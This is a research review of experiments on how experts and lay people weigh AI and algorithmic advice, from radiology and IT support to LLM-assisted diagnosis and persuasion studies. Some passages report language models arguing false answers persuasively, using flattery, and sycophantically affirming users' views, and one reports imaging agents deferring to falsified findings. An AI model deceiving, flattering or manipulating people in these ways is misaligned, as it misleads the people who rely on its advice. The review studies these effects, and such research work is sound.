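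Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, analysed an experiment with 154 IT support workers doing their ordinary work at a large Indian technology company. The workers resolved "help tickets", the requests that other employees submit when something breaks. The company had more than 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one could take 30 minutes. A new tool matched the text of a ticket to the most likely instructions and then carried out whichever set the worker selected. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this.

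Each worker had four hours to resolve four tickets by hand and, in most cases, the same four with the tool. Overall, the workers resolved about as many tickets with the tool as without it. Those with up to three years in IT did worse with the tool, those with moderate experience did better, and those with ten years or more did about the same.

Allen and Choudhury explain this with two opposing effects of experience. Experience makes workers better at judging whether a suggestion is right, though each extra year adds less, and it also makes them more reluctant to accept suggestions. The least and most experienced workers often rejected correct suggestions by handing the ticket back to be resolved manually. The newest workers handed back harder tickets, which took their peers nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones they attempted. The most experienced workers handed back tickets that were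 no harder than the ones they kept, so difficulty does not seem to have been their reason.

On the tickets they attempted, workers with more experience were more likely to succeed, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance in the strictest analysis. Experience was not randomly assigned, and managers strongly encouraged staff to volunteer. Workers at different levels also received different tickets, but the same pattern appeared among middle-level workers alone, who all drew from the same pool.

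In interviews, experienced workers said they felt responsible for what might happen after they accepted a suggestion, a reason for discounting advice that the experiments could not detect. One said that a newcomer would match the ticket and click, while a senior person has to ask what happens if a key server goes down. Another, with 13 years of experience, said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook."

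The experiment measured only whether a ticket got resolved, so its results don't show any benefit from this caution. Suppose that accepting a correct suggestion saves 30 minutes and the worker cannot check it first. If the tool is right 90% of the time, accepting every suggestion saves an average of 27 minutes per ticket, before subtracting the time lost to wrong ones. It saves time overall only if a wrong suggestion leads to less than 270 minutes of lost time on average. Taking down a key server could easily lead to more. The experienced workers may therefore have been right to hesitate even if they misjudged how often the tool erred.

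A senior alignment researcher who signs off on a finding is in a similar position. If the finding is wrong, colleagues who build on it may lose months of work, and the researcher has to answer for it. This could make the researcher more reluctant than a junior colleague to rely on an AI agent's analysis, even if both think it equally likely to be right. An experiment that scores only accuracy would count that reluctance as aversion.

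There is little newer evidence on expertise. The 2026 experiments on financial advice had no human adviser for comparison, so Logg and colleagues' experiment, though small, is more informative about experts.

### When an expert's discount is right

An expert is right to discount an algorithm's advice when they have important information that the algorithm lacks. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, a government employee who had heard that sanctions were being prepared would have been right to ignore advice that put the chance of sanctions at 12%, but would have had no such reason to ignore the advice about the man's weight.

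Allen and Choudhury cite an experiment in which novices used an algorithm to search for earlier inventions relevant to a patent application. Only the novices who also received knowledge from expert patent examiners, including key information the algorithm had missed, could use its results properly.

Extra information does not by itself let experts outperform an algorithm, though, since the clinicians in Grove and Meehl's review usually had more of it than the formula and still did no better. Experts also tend to overestimate how much they know that the algorithm doesn't. Allen and Choudhury mention a related explanation from research on advice. People know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, so their own opinion seems better supported.

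How far an expert discounts advice implies a judgment about the adviser's accuracy relative to their own, which the expert can examine. If the two sets of errors are independent, an expert who moves 30% of the way toward the advice is acting as if the adviser's errors had about one and a half times the spread of their own. For an expert who moves 10% of the way, the figure is three times. A national security professional might be that much more accurate than a tournament average on a question about their own department, but it is hard to see how they could be on a question about Tesla's deliveries.

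A justified discount should therefore be larger on questions where the expert has relevant private knowledge. The attorneys showed some of this selectivity, while the most experienced IT workers handed back easy and hard tickets alike. A researcher reading an AI agent's analysis might know that one of the datasets was mislabelled, or that an earlier attempt at the same experiment failed for a reason nobody wrote down. A general feeling that the agent lacks experience is a much weaker reason to discount its analysis.

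Allen and Choudhury cite a 2017 study of grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health, which found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects close to their own work. Similarly, a senior researcher is likely to know the most about an agent's analysis when it concerns a question they have published on, but they also have the most reason to want a particular answer to that question.

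## Radiologists who read scans with AI predictions

Logg and colleagues showed that national security professionals took little advice, but they couldn't show how much the professionals should have taken, because nobody had measured what they already knew. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues came closer to answering that question for radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first circulated in 2023, latest version August 2026). They recorded what the same radiologist concluded from the same scan with and without an AI's prediction, which let them estimate how far the prediction moved the radiologist and how far it should have.

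### Four ways to read a chest X-ray

The experiment included 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 were staff at VinMec, a healthcare group in Vietnam. For each possible finding, such as an opacity in the lungs, the radiologists gave the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

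Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The AI was CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each finding but had no access to the history. Before they started, the radiologists read that the AI performed at or near expert level and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions.

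Agarwal and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. In the second, the VinMec radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to read all 324 cases. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with this panel.

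Measured this way, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning it had an 85% chance of giving a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. A formula combining a radiologist's probability with the AI's had an AUC of 0.88 and was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

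### No gain on average

The AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. When they had only the X-ray, the probabilities they gave differed from the panel's verdict, coded as 0 or 1, by 0.226 on average. Adding the AI's predictions increased this error by 0.003, which is well within the range of chance. Adding the clinical history reduced the error by 0.009, or about 4%.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and those predictions fell by 18%, and they spent about 4% longer on each patient. Moving closer to the AI made them more accurate when it gave a probability close to zero, but less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Overall, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate.

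The AI also seemed to help radiologists who were unsure on their own and to hurt those who were confident that a finding was absent. This second pattern is weaker evidence, because a radiologist who gives a very low probability on one reading will tend to give a less extreme one on the next, with or without an AI. When the finding is absent, the second answer will look worse.

The harm from middling predictions is harder to explain. A radiologist who knew exactly how informative the AI was could ignore a useless prediction, so seeing the AI's predictions should never make that radiologist worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading.

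### The model, step by step

Their model uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below and positive above. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence can be added together.

A reader first studies the X-ray and reaches some log-odds, H, that the finding is present. The AI's prediction then adds evidence worth

U = ln [ P(prediction | finding present, own reading) / P(prediction | finding absent, own reading) ]

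To see what this means, take all the patients who looked the same to this reader. U measures how much more often the AI gives this prediction to those who have the finding than to those who don't. If the AI only repeats what the reader has already seen, the prediction is equally common in both groups and U is 0. A Bayesian reader, who combines evidence exactly as probability theory requires, ends at

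H + U

A reader who forgets about the overlap uses a different quantity, V, which leaves out the words "own reading" from the formula. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, V is the log-odds of its prediction minus the log-odds of the finding's base rate, the share of all patients who have it. Agarwal and colleagues allow the reader to weight the evidence wrongly too, so that the final log-odds are

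d × H + b × (U or V)

The Bayesian reader has b = d = 1 and uses U. A reader with b smaller than d gives the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They call using V instead of U signal dependence neglect.

U was hard to estimate because nobody can observe everything a radiologist noticed in an image. Agarwal and colleagues trained a machine learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions. They estimated U as the model's log-odds minus the radiologist's own. They then checked which version of the equation best matched what radiologists reported after seeing the AI's prediction.

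The model that best matched the radiologists' judgments treated the AI's evidence as independent of what they had already seen. It put a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own reading, where a weight of 1 would mean taking the evidence at face value. Statistical tests rejected the versions that allowed for dependence between the two.

A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight (b below 1, with d = 1) moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If this changes their decision, the new decision is the one a Bayesian would make, so seeing the prediction can't make their decision worse. Ignoring the overlap can make V too large or even give it the wrong sign. The AI made some readings worse, which is evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap.

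### Two errors that partly cancel

Suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, which is −0.85 in log-odds. The AI's prediction is 60%, or 0.41 in log-odds, and the base rate of 15% is −1.73. The AI's evidence taken at face value, V, is 0.41 + 1.73 = 2.14. But the AI's prediction is based mostly on the same shadow, so suppose the true extra evidence, U, is only 0.50. To keep the example simple, d is 1.

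| Reader | Final log-odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | −0.85 + 0.50 = −0.35 | 41% |
| Gives the AI too little weight | −0.85 + 0.26 × 0.50 = −0.72 | 33% |
| Ignores the overlap | −0.85 + 2.14 = 1.29 | 78% |
| Makes both errors | −0.85 + 0.26 × 2.14 = −0.29 | 43% |

The reader who makes both errors arrives at 43%, within two points of the correct 41%. With the estimated d of 0.88 instead of 1, they would arrive at 45%. Someone who noticed that this reader gives the AI's prediction only a quarter of its face value might advise them to trust it more. If the advice worked, the reader's answer would rise to 78%, far above the correct one.

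The errors do not always cancel. Suppose instead that the radiologist sees a worrying shadow and estimates a 60% chance of the finding, while the AI predicts 35%. The AI's prediction is above the base rate, so at face value it is evidence for the finding (V = 1.12). But the AI processed the same shadow and gave only 35%, which should make the radiologist less worried. If U is −0.50, a Bayesian would lower the estimate from 60% to 48%, but the reader who makes both errors would raise it to 67%.

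Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' readings in this way. In 22.5% of them, U and V had opposite signs, and seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042. In 25.1%, V had the right sign and was no larger than U, and the error fell by 0.095. In 52.4%, V had the right sign but was too large, and the error rose by 0.032. The weighted average of these effects is close to zero, consistent with the average result.

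By the same calculation, a Bayesian reader would have reduced the error by about 0.08, roughly a third of the error without the AI. This may overstate the possible gain from using the AI better, because the Bayesian benchmark also corrects any bias in the radiologists' own probabilities.

The overlap corresponds to the correlation r in the formula for the best weight on advice. It is likely to be large when a senior alignment researcher and an AI agent have read the same transcripts of a model's behaviour.

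### Doubts and follow-ups

The experiment had no human adviser, so the low weight on the AI could be ordinary advice discounting instead of algorithm aversion. The estimated underweighting also depends on taking the radiologists' stated probabilities at face value. When Agarwal and colleagues first recalibrated the unaided probabilities to match how often each finding was present, the weight on the AI rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own reading fell to 0.64. The version that ignores the overlap again fitted the data much better than the others. The evidence that radiologists neglect the overlap is therefore stronger than the evidence that they underweight the AI.

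The AI's lead over the radiologists is also uncertain, because the figure of 78% depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel's verdict with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. However, the AI's assistance did not show a large benefit under any of the alternative standards.

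Some radiologists could win a $120 bonus for accuracy. When they read scans without the clinical history, seeing the AI's prediction moved their assessments 0.054 closer to it, compared with 0.033 for radiologists who were not offered the bonus, but the bonus group did not become more accurate. The difference in movement might be due to chance, since a joint test of all the effects of the bonus on closeness to the AI was not significant.

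Later work supports parts of this account. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that participants underweighted the AI, and its re-analysis of the radiologists' data found the same. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that an informative AI prediction can make decisions worse when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives when assistance helps, when it does harm and when the AI should decide alone, depending on the AI's ability and this overlap. The last two papers are theoretical, so they show that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is.

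According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2024 re-analysis found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from AI predictions. A 2026 re-analysis by Daniel Martin found larger gains among radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, hospitals should divide cases between radiologists and the AI. In their calculation for lung opacities, the AI decides nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. They caution that their conclusion might not hold for generative AI. It also depends on the AI's probabilities being a good guide to which cases it can handle, and nobody has shown that an AI agent's confidence in its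 research findings is a good guide to which findings are right.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists who give an AI too little weight on average can still make serious mistakes by following it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

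*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly. The last column of the table below shows their estimated accuracy on a set like the final 40 mammograms, where 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
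| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A reader who copied every AI suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The inexperienced and moderately experienced readers did worse, and the very experienced readers did about the same. All three groups also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they relied on the AI both too much and too little in the same sitting.

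The inexperienced readers hardly distinguished between correct and incorrect suggestions. They agreed with about 80% of the correct ones and misrated about 80% of the mammograms with an incorrect one, though they might have made some of those mistakes without the suggestion. Very experienced readers did distinguish between them, but incorrect suggestions still lowered their accuracy by 37 percentage points.

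These figures compare how the readers did with correct and incorrect suggestions, so they do not show how well the readers would have done without any. The AI was also simulated, so *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the numbers to practice. Ten correct suggestions in a row gave the readers good reason to trust the AI, but the next 40 were less reliable.

The result is compatible with the low weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated. Their radiologists moved a slider, so a small influence from the AI produced a small change. When readers must choose a category, a small influence can make them switch if they were already close to choosing another. Similarly, an analysis that barely changes a senior researcher's view could still change their decision about whether a finding goes into a report.

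Similar effects appear with other scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans unremarkable without seeing the AI's mark and 23% after seeing it. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, so the differences between the groups are rough estimates.

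When an AI misses a cancer, it can also lead radiologists to miss it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases less. Dijkstra offered a similar explanation for the people who always agreed with his faulty expert system.

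According to RSNA, which published the mammogram study, Dratsch suggested safeguards such as showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw a probability for each finding and did not become more accurate on average. Showing uncertainty may make people more cautious without helping them judge how much of the AI's evidence they already have.

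### Low ratings for advice that doctors still followed

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) varied the label on the advice, which neither of the two experiments above did. It tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and a piece of advice, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two.

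Human experts wrote all the advice, but about half the doctors read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep learning model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The descriptions were otherwise almost identical, and both gave the source a record on par with experts in the field. This avoids the imbalance between the labels in the first experiments by Logg and colleagues.

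The doctors rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7 on how much they agreed with it, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. Radiologists rated advice 0.53 points lower when it was labeled as coming from AI (p = .001). The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. By this measure, only the radiologists, the more expert group, showed algorithm aversion.

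Diagnostic accuracy, by contrast, was about 40 percentage points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and about 38 points higher among the other physicians. The label made no reliable difference to accuracy in either group. The estimate of its effect on radiologists is imprecise, however, and is consistent with the label changing their odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of up to about 2.2.

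Wrong advice misled a large share of both groups. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Radiologists therefore rejected the wrong advice about half the time, and the other physicians a little under 40% of the time. Doctors were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, but often not doubtful enough to change it.

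The doctors saw the advice together with the X-ray, so they could not form their own opinion first. Gaube and colleagues suggest that this may have anchored them to the advised diagnosis and led them to look for features that confirmed it. In experiments on weight on advice (WOA), people give their own estimate first and then tend to stick to it. The order in which an expert sees the evidence and the advice might therefore matter more than who supplied the advice. A researcher who reads an AI agent's summary before looking at the data is in the same position as these doctors, while one who looks at the data first is closer to the position of the national security professionals.

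The radiologists averaged seven years of experience, and about 68% were between 25 and 34. Those with more experience diagnosed more accurately, so a more senior group would probably have followed the wrong advice less often.

It can be hard to measure how much experts gain from advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 106 radiologists were already accurate on most cases, so advice had little room to improve their diagnoses.

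AI systems may respond to source labels when doctors do not. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) tested whether AI agents that interpret medical images would give way to false findings. The stated source made a difference, although the test had assumed, in line with the doctors' results, that it would not. The comparison is less clean than the one with doctors, as the paper acknowledges. If the result holds up, an agent that checks another agent's analysis could be swayed by who supposedly wrote it.

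### What experts say about AI and what they do with it

The two X-ray experiments seem to contradict each other. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated AI advice lower than human advice but followed it as often. In the survey at the end of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, only 16% of radiologists considered the AI inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to be helpful in practice, yet the radiologists gave its predictions about a quarter of the weight they would have given them at face value.

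The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they made different comparisons. Gaube and colleagues compared an AI with a human adviser, while Agarwal and colleagues compared the weight radiologists gave the AI with the weight they should have given it. A radiologist can think an AI is accurate but still prefer a colleague's opinion and trust their own reading most. A manager can't predict from any of these attitudes how much the AI will change the radiologist's diagnosis.

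Gaube and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap they found between ratings and behaviour. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, the ratings may not have reflected what the doctors thought, or the doctors may have given answers that seemed socially acceptable. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A radiologist may feel some pressure to sound sceptical of a machine that does part of their job. Senior researchers could feel the same pressure about AI agents, or the opposite pressure if they work at a company that builds them.

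People's stated attitudes to AI can be more or less favourable than their behaviour. They were more favourable in the pooled studies by Qin and colleagues, but the radiologists who read advice labelled as an AI's rated it lower and still used it. A team that surveys its senior researchers therefore can't correct the answers by assuming that everyone misstates their trust in the same direction.

Counting changed answers can miss part of an AI's influence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons varied and included the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A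 measure such as WOA, applied only to the category, would record no influence in those cases, although a doctor who has become more confident may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

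## People advised by language models that are sometimes wrong

Most of the AI tools in the experiments with radiologists gave a probability, a category or a mark on an image, and the forecasting models gave a number. A language model also gives reasons, answers objections and usually sounds confident. A forecast that misses by 20 percentiles is obviously wrong once the true answer is known, but a language model's error may be one false step in an otherwise sound argument, which the reader has to find.

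A model's explanations can help people as well as mislead them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that an explanation can help a physician check a suggested diagnosis, but that it is unclear how different kinds of explanation affect physicians' decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident language makes over-reliance more likely, though none of the studies in the review tested this directly.

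### Physicians with a chatbot

An early trial seemed to show physicians making too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed their three leading diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

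The physicians may not have received advice as good as the 92% suggests, so they did not necessarily ignore good advice. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts before testing the model alone. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 7 of the 25 with access had used the chatbot at most once before. The scoring also gave points for each correct piece of evidence, which may favour a model that writes long, complete answers.

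Later trials with physicians had better results. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks in one trial, and other work suggests larger benefits when physicians are also trained to use AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk on four studies, also mentions significant gains in accuracy but warns that physicians remain vulnerable to the model's errors.

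### Errors planted in the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of whether errors in a language model's advice affect physicians' diagnoses. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half had access to the original recommendations, and the other half to versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

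Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

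These averages understate the harm from a single wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If the whole loss came from the other half, physicians chose the right diagnosis about 29 points less often in those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did would be about 41 points. The true figure is lower if physicians who noticed an error also started to ignore good advice on other cases.

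The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It does show that physicians with 20 hours of training were still susceptible to errors, even when they were free to ignore the advice. Physicians without the training might have done even worse, but the trial did not include any.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

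Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light is the more likely cause, since physicians cannot tell from a general accuracy figure which three recommendations are wrong. The traffic light may work less well outside a trial, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. If a model makes a mistake because of a gap in its training data, other models may well make the same mistake and give it a green light. A team that uses several models to check an AI agent's analysis would have the same problem.

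### An assistant that was always right or always wrong

Physicians in these trials faced only a few errors, and the results do not show how their reliance changed from case to case. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. They got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible and allowed to make false claims. The students read only that they would talk to an "advisor" who might not always be correct.

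On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, one the student had felt least sure about, the assistant always disagreed with the student's original answer.

On that question, 95% of students switched to the assistant's answer if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Students therefore learned from its record, but most still followed it after it had been wrong all four times. Across all groups, the assistant persuaded 82% of students when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance.

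The conversations lasted just over a minute on average. Students' confidence in their answer to the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%.

Some trust after four errors can be reasonable if people bring their earlier experience of chatbots with them. Suppose that experience amounts to *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones. After *n* more answers, of which *k* are right, a standard estimate of the chatbot's accuracy is

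(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Someone who has seen a model give 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones would estimate its accuracy at 80%, then lower that to 57% after four more errors in a row. With 80 right and 20 wrong, the same four errors would lower the estimate only to 77%. But the four errors in the experiment should count for more than this, because they came on the same kind of question as the fifth. The participants in the 2015 forecasting studies had no such history with the model, which may be one reason they were quicker to drop it.

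Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who did not learn the correct answers. This time, about the same share switched on the fifth question whether the assistant had always been right (90%), been right half the time (88%) or always been wrong (89%). Reliance did not increase over the five conversations in any group, which suggests that students trusted the assistant from the start and needed evidence to stop.

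### A correct answer given up

The first two experiments took place at different times with different students, so Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to learn the correct answers or not. People may also be easy to persuade on questions they are unsure about, so the fifth question was now the one students had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students saw only the assistant's answer, without a conversation.

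The table gives the share of students who gave up their correct answer for the assistant's wrong one.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the true answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Always right, bare answer | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong, bare answer | 6% | 16% |

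Feedback reduced reliance on the bad assistant from 48% to 21%, but raised reliance on the good assistant, which was wrong on this question, from 38% to 67%. Averaged over the two assistants, about as many students gave up a correct answer with feedback (44%) as without it (43%). Students learned from feedback which assistant to trust, but not how to recognise when that assistant's argument was wrong.

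Conversations were much more persuasive than bare answers (42% against 17% overall). This is fairly direct evidence for the concern in *Augmentation or erosion?*, since the wrong answer was the same and the conversations only added an argument for it. The effect of the track record did not differ reliably between conversations and bare answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may learn how often the source is right, whether or not they also build rapport with it.

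Being able to question the assistant was a weak safeguard. Across the four experiments, language models gave up a false position in 8.0% of the conversations in which they had to defend one, and a true position once in 1,467 conversations. Backing down is therefore a strong sign that a model was wrong, but people can infer little about whether it was right when it doesn't. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in Experiment 4, never backed down in 702 conversations, partly because the experimenters had dropped some questions on which GPT-4.5 often did.

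Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. When the assistant flattered someone in its first message, the odds that the person would adopt its answer were about 2.5 times as high. This is only a correlation, and the assistant may have flattered people more when they sounded easy to persuade. The experimenters also told the models to persuade, so the results apply most directly to an assistant that pursues a goal of its own. Students in Experiment 1 thought it about equally likely that the assistant was mistaken and that it had been instructed to mislead them.

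### Human advisers under the same instructions

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another online participant given the same instructions to persuade. The 263 people in the analysis all received advice and learned the correct answer after each question. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time.

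The model's record also mattered more than the human's. On the last question, 90% of people adopted the model's answer if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the shares were 51% and 45%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. People therefore reacted more strongly to a machine's mistakes than to a person's, as Dietvorst and colleagues had proposed in 2015. But they relied on the unreliable model at least as much as on the equally unreliable human, so this is not algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

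Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may think machines behave more consistently than humans, and so treat a machine's record as a better guide to its next answer. Alternatively, the human advisers may have argued too badly to get credit for being right. Many did not know the subject, and when they had to defend a true answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, such as the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with 4.8% of the model's.

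The study compared a model with human advisers, without telling participants which they were talking to. Of those who talked to the model, 94% identified it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. The model's advantage probably came mostly from what it wrote rather than from a preference for machines. An experienced colleague would presumably argue better than a random online participant, so the 18-point gap is a poor guide to how a senior researcher would treat an AI agent and a colleague.

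Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when their answer was true and 33% when it was false. The model persuaded people 78% of the time when its answer was true and 63% when it was false, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. If the model's difference is real but small, people can spot a bad argument more easily when it comes from another person than from a language model.

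### Better ratings and the same donations

An adviser that people rate highly does not necessarily change what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, with a final sample of 572 participants, some of whom acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, they chatted with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. The experimenters told participants which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those advised by a person believed their adviser was human.

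People rated the language model as much more rational (d = 0.98), trustworthy (0.92) and convincing (0.91) than the human adviser, but the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences in donations could be due to chance, though there is only weak evidence that the model had no effect compared with no advice.

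One reason the donations did not differ may be that the two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same amount when they named one, £36.70 for the model and £35.90 for the humans. When the experimenters asked the model directly, however, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the user's view in conversation. It affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

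People who found their adviser more agreeable in this way also considered the adviser less manipulative, whether it was a model or a human. This is a correlation, but it suggests that high ratings can reflect agreement as much as quality. A researcher could rate an AI agent's assessment of their hypothesis highly because it matches what they already believed. But this experiment cannot show whether anyone relied on the advice too much, because decisions about donations have no correct answer.

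### The City Manager game

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) measured how much people relied on advice in a task with correct answers. As part of a university course, 69 participants played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a forecast, saw advice and revised the forecast. They learned the outcome immediately afterwards in 20 of the 32 rounds. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" assistant or a human expert. The experimenters had set the advised numbers in advance, so the game tests how people respond to these labels, not to a language model's arguments.

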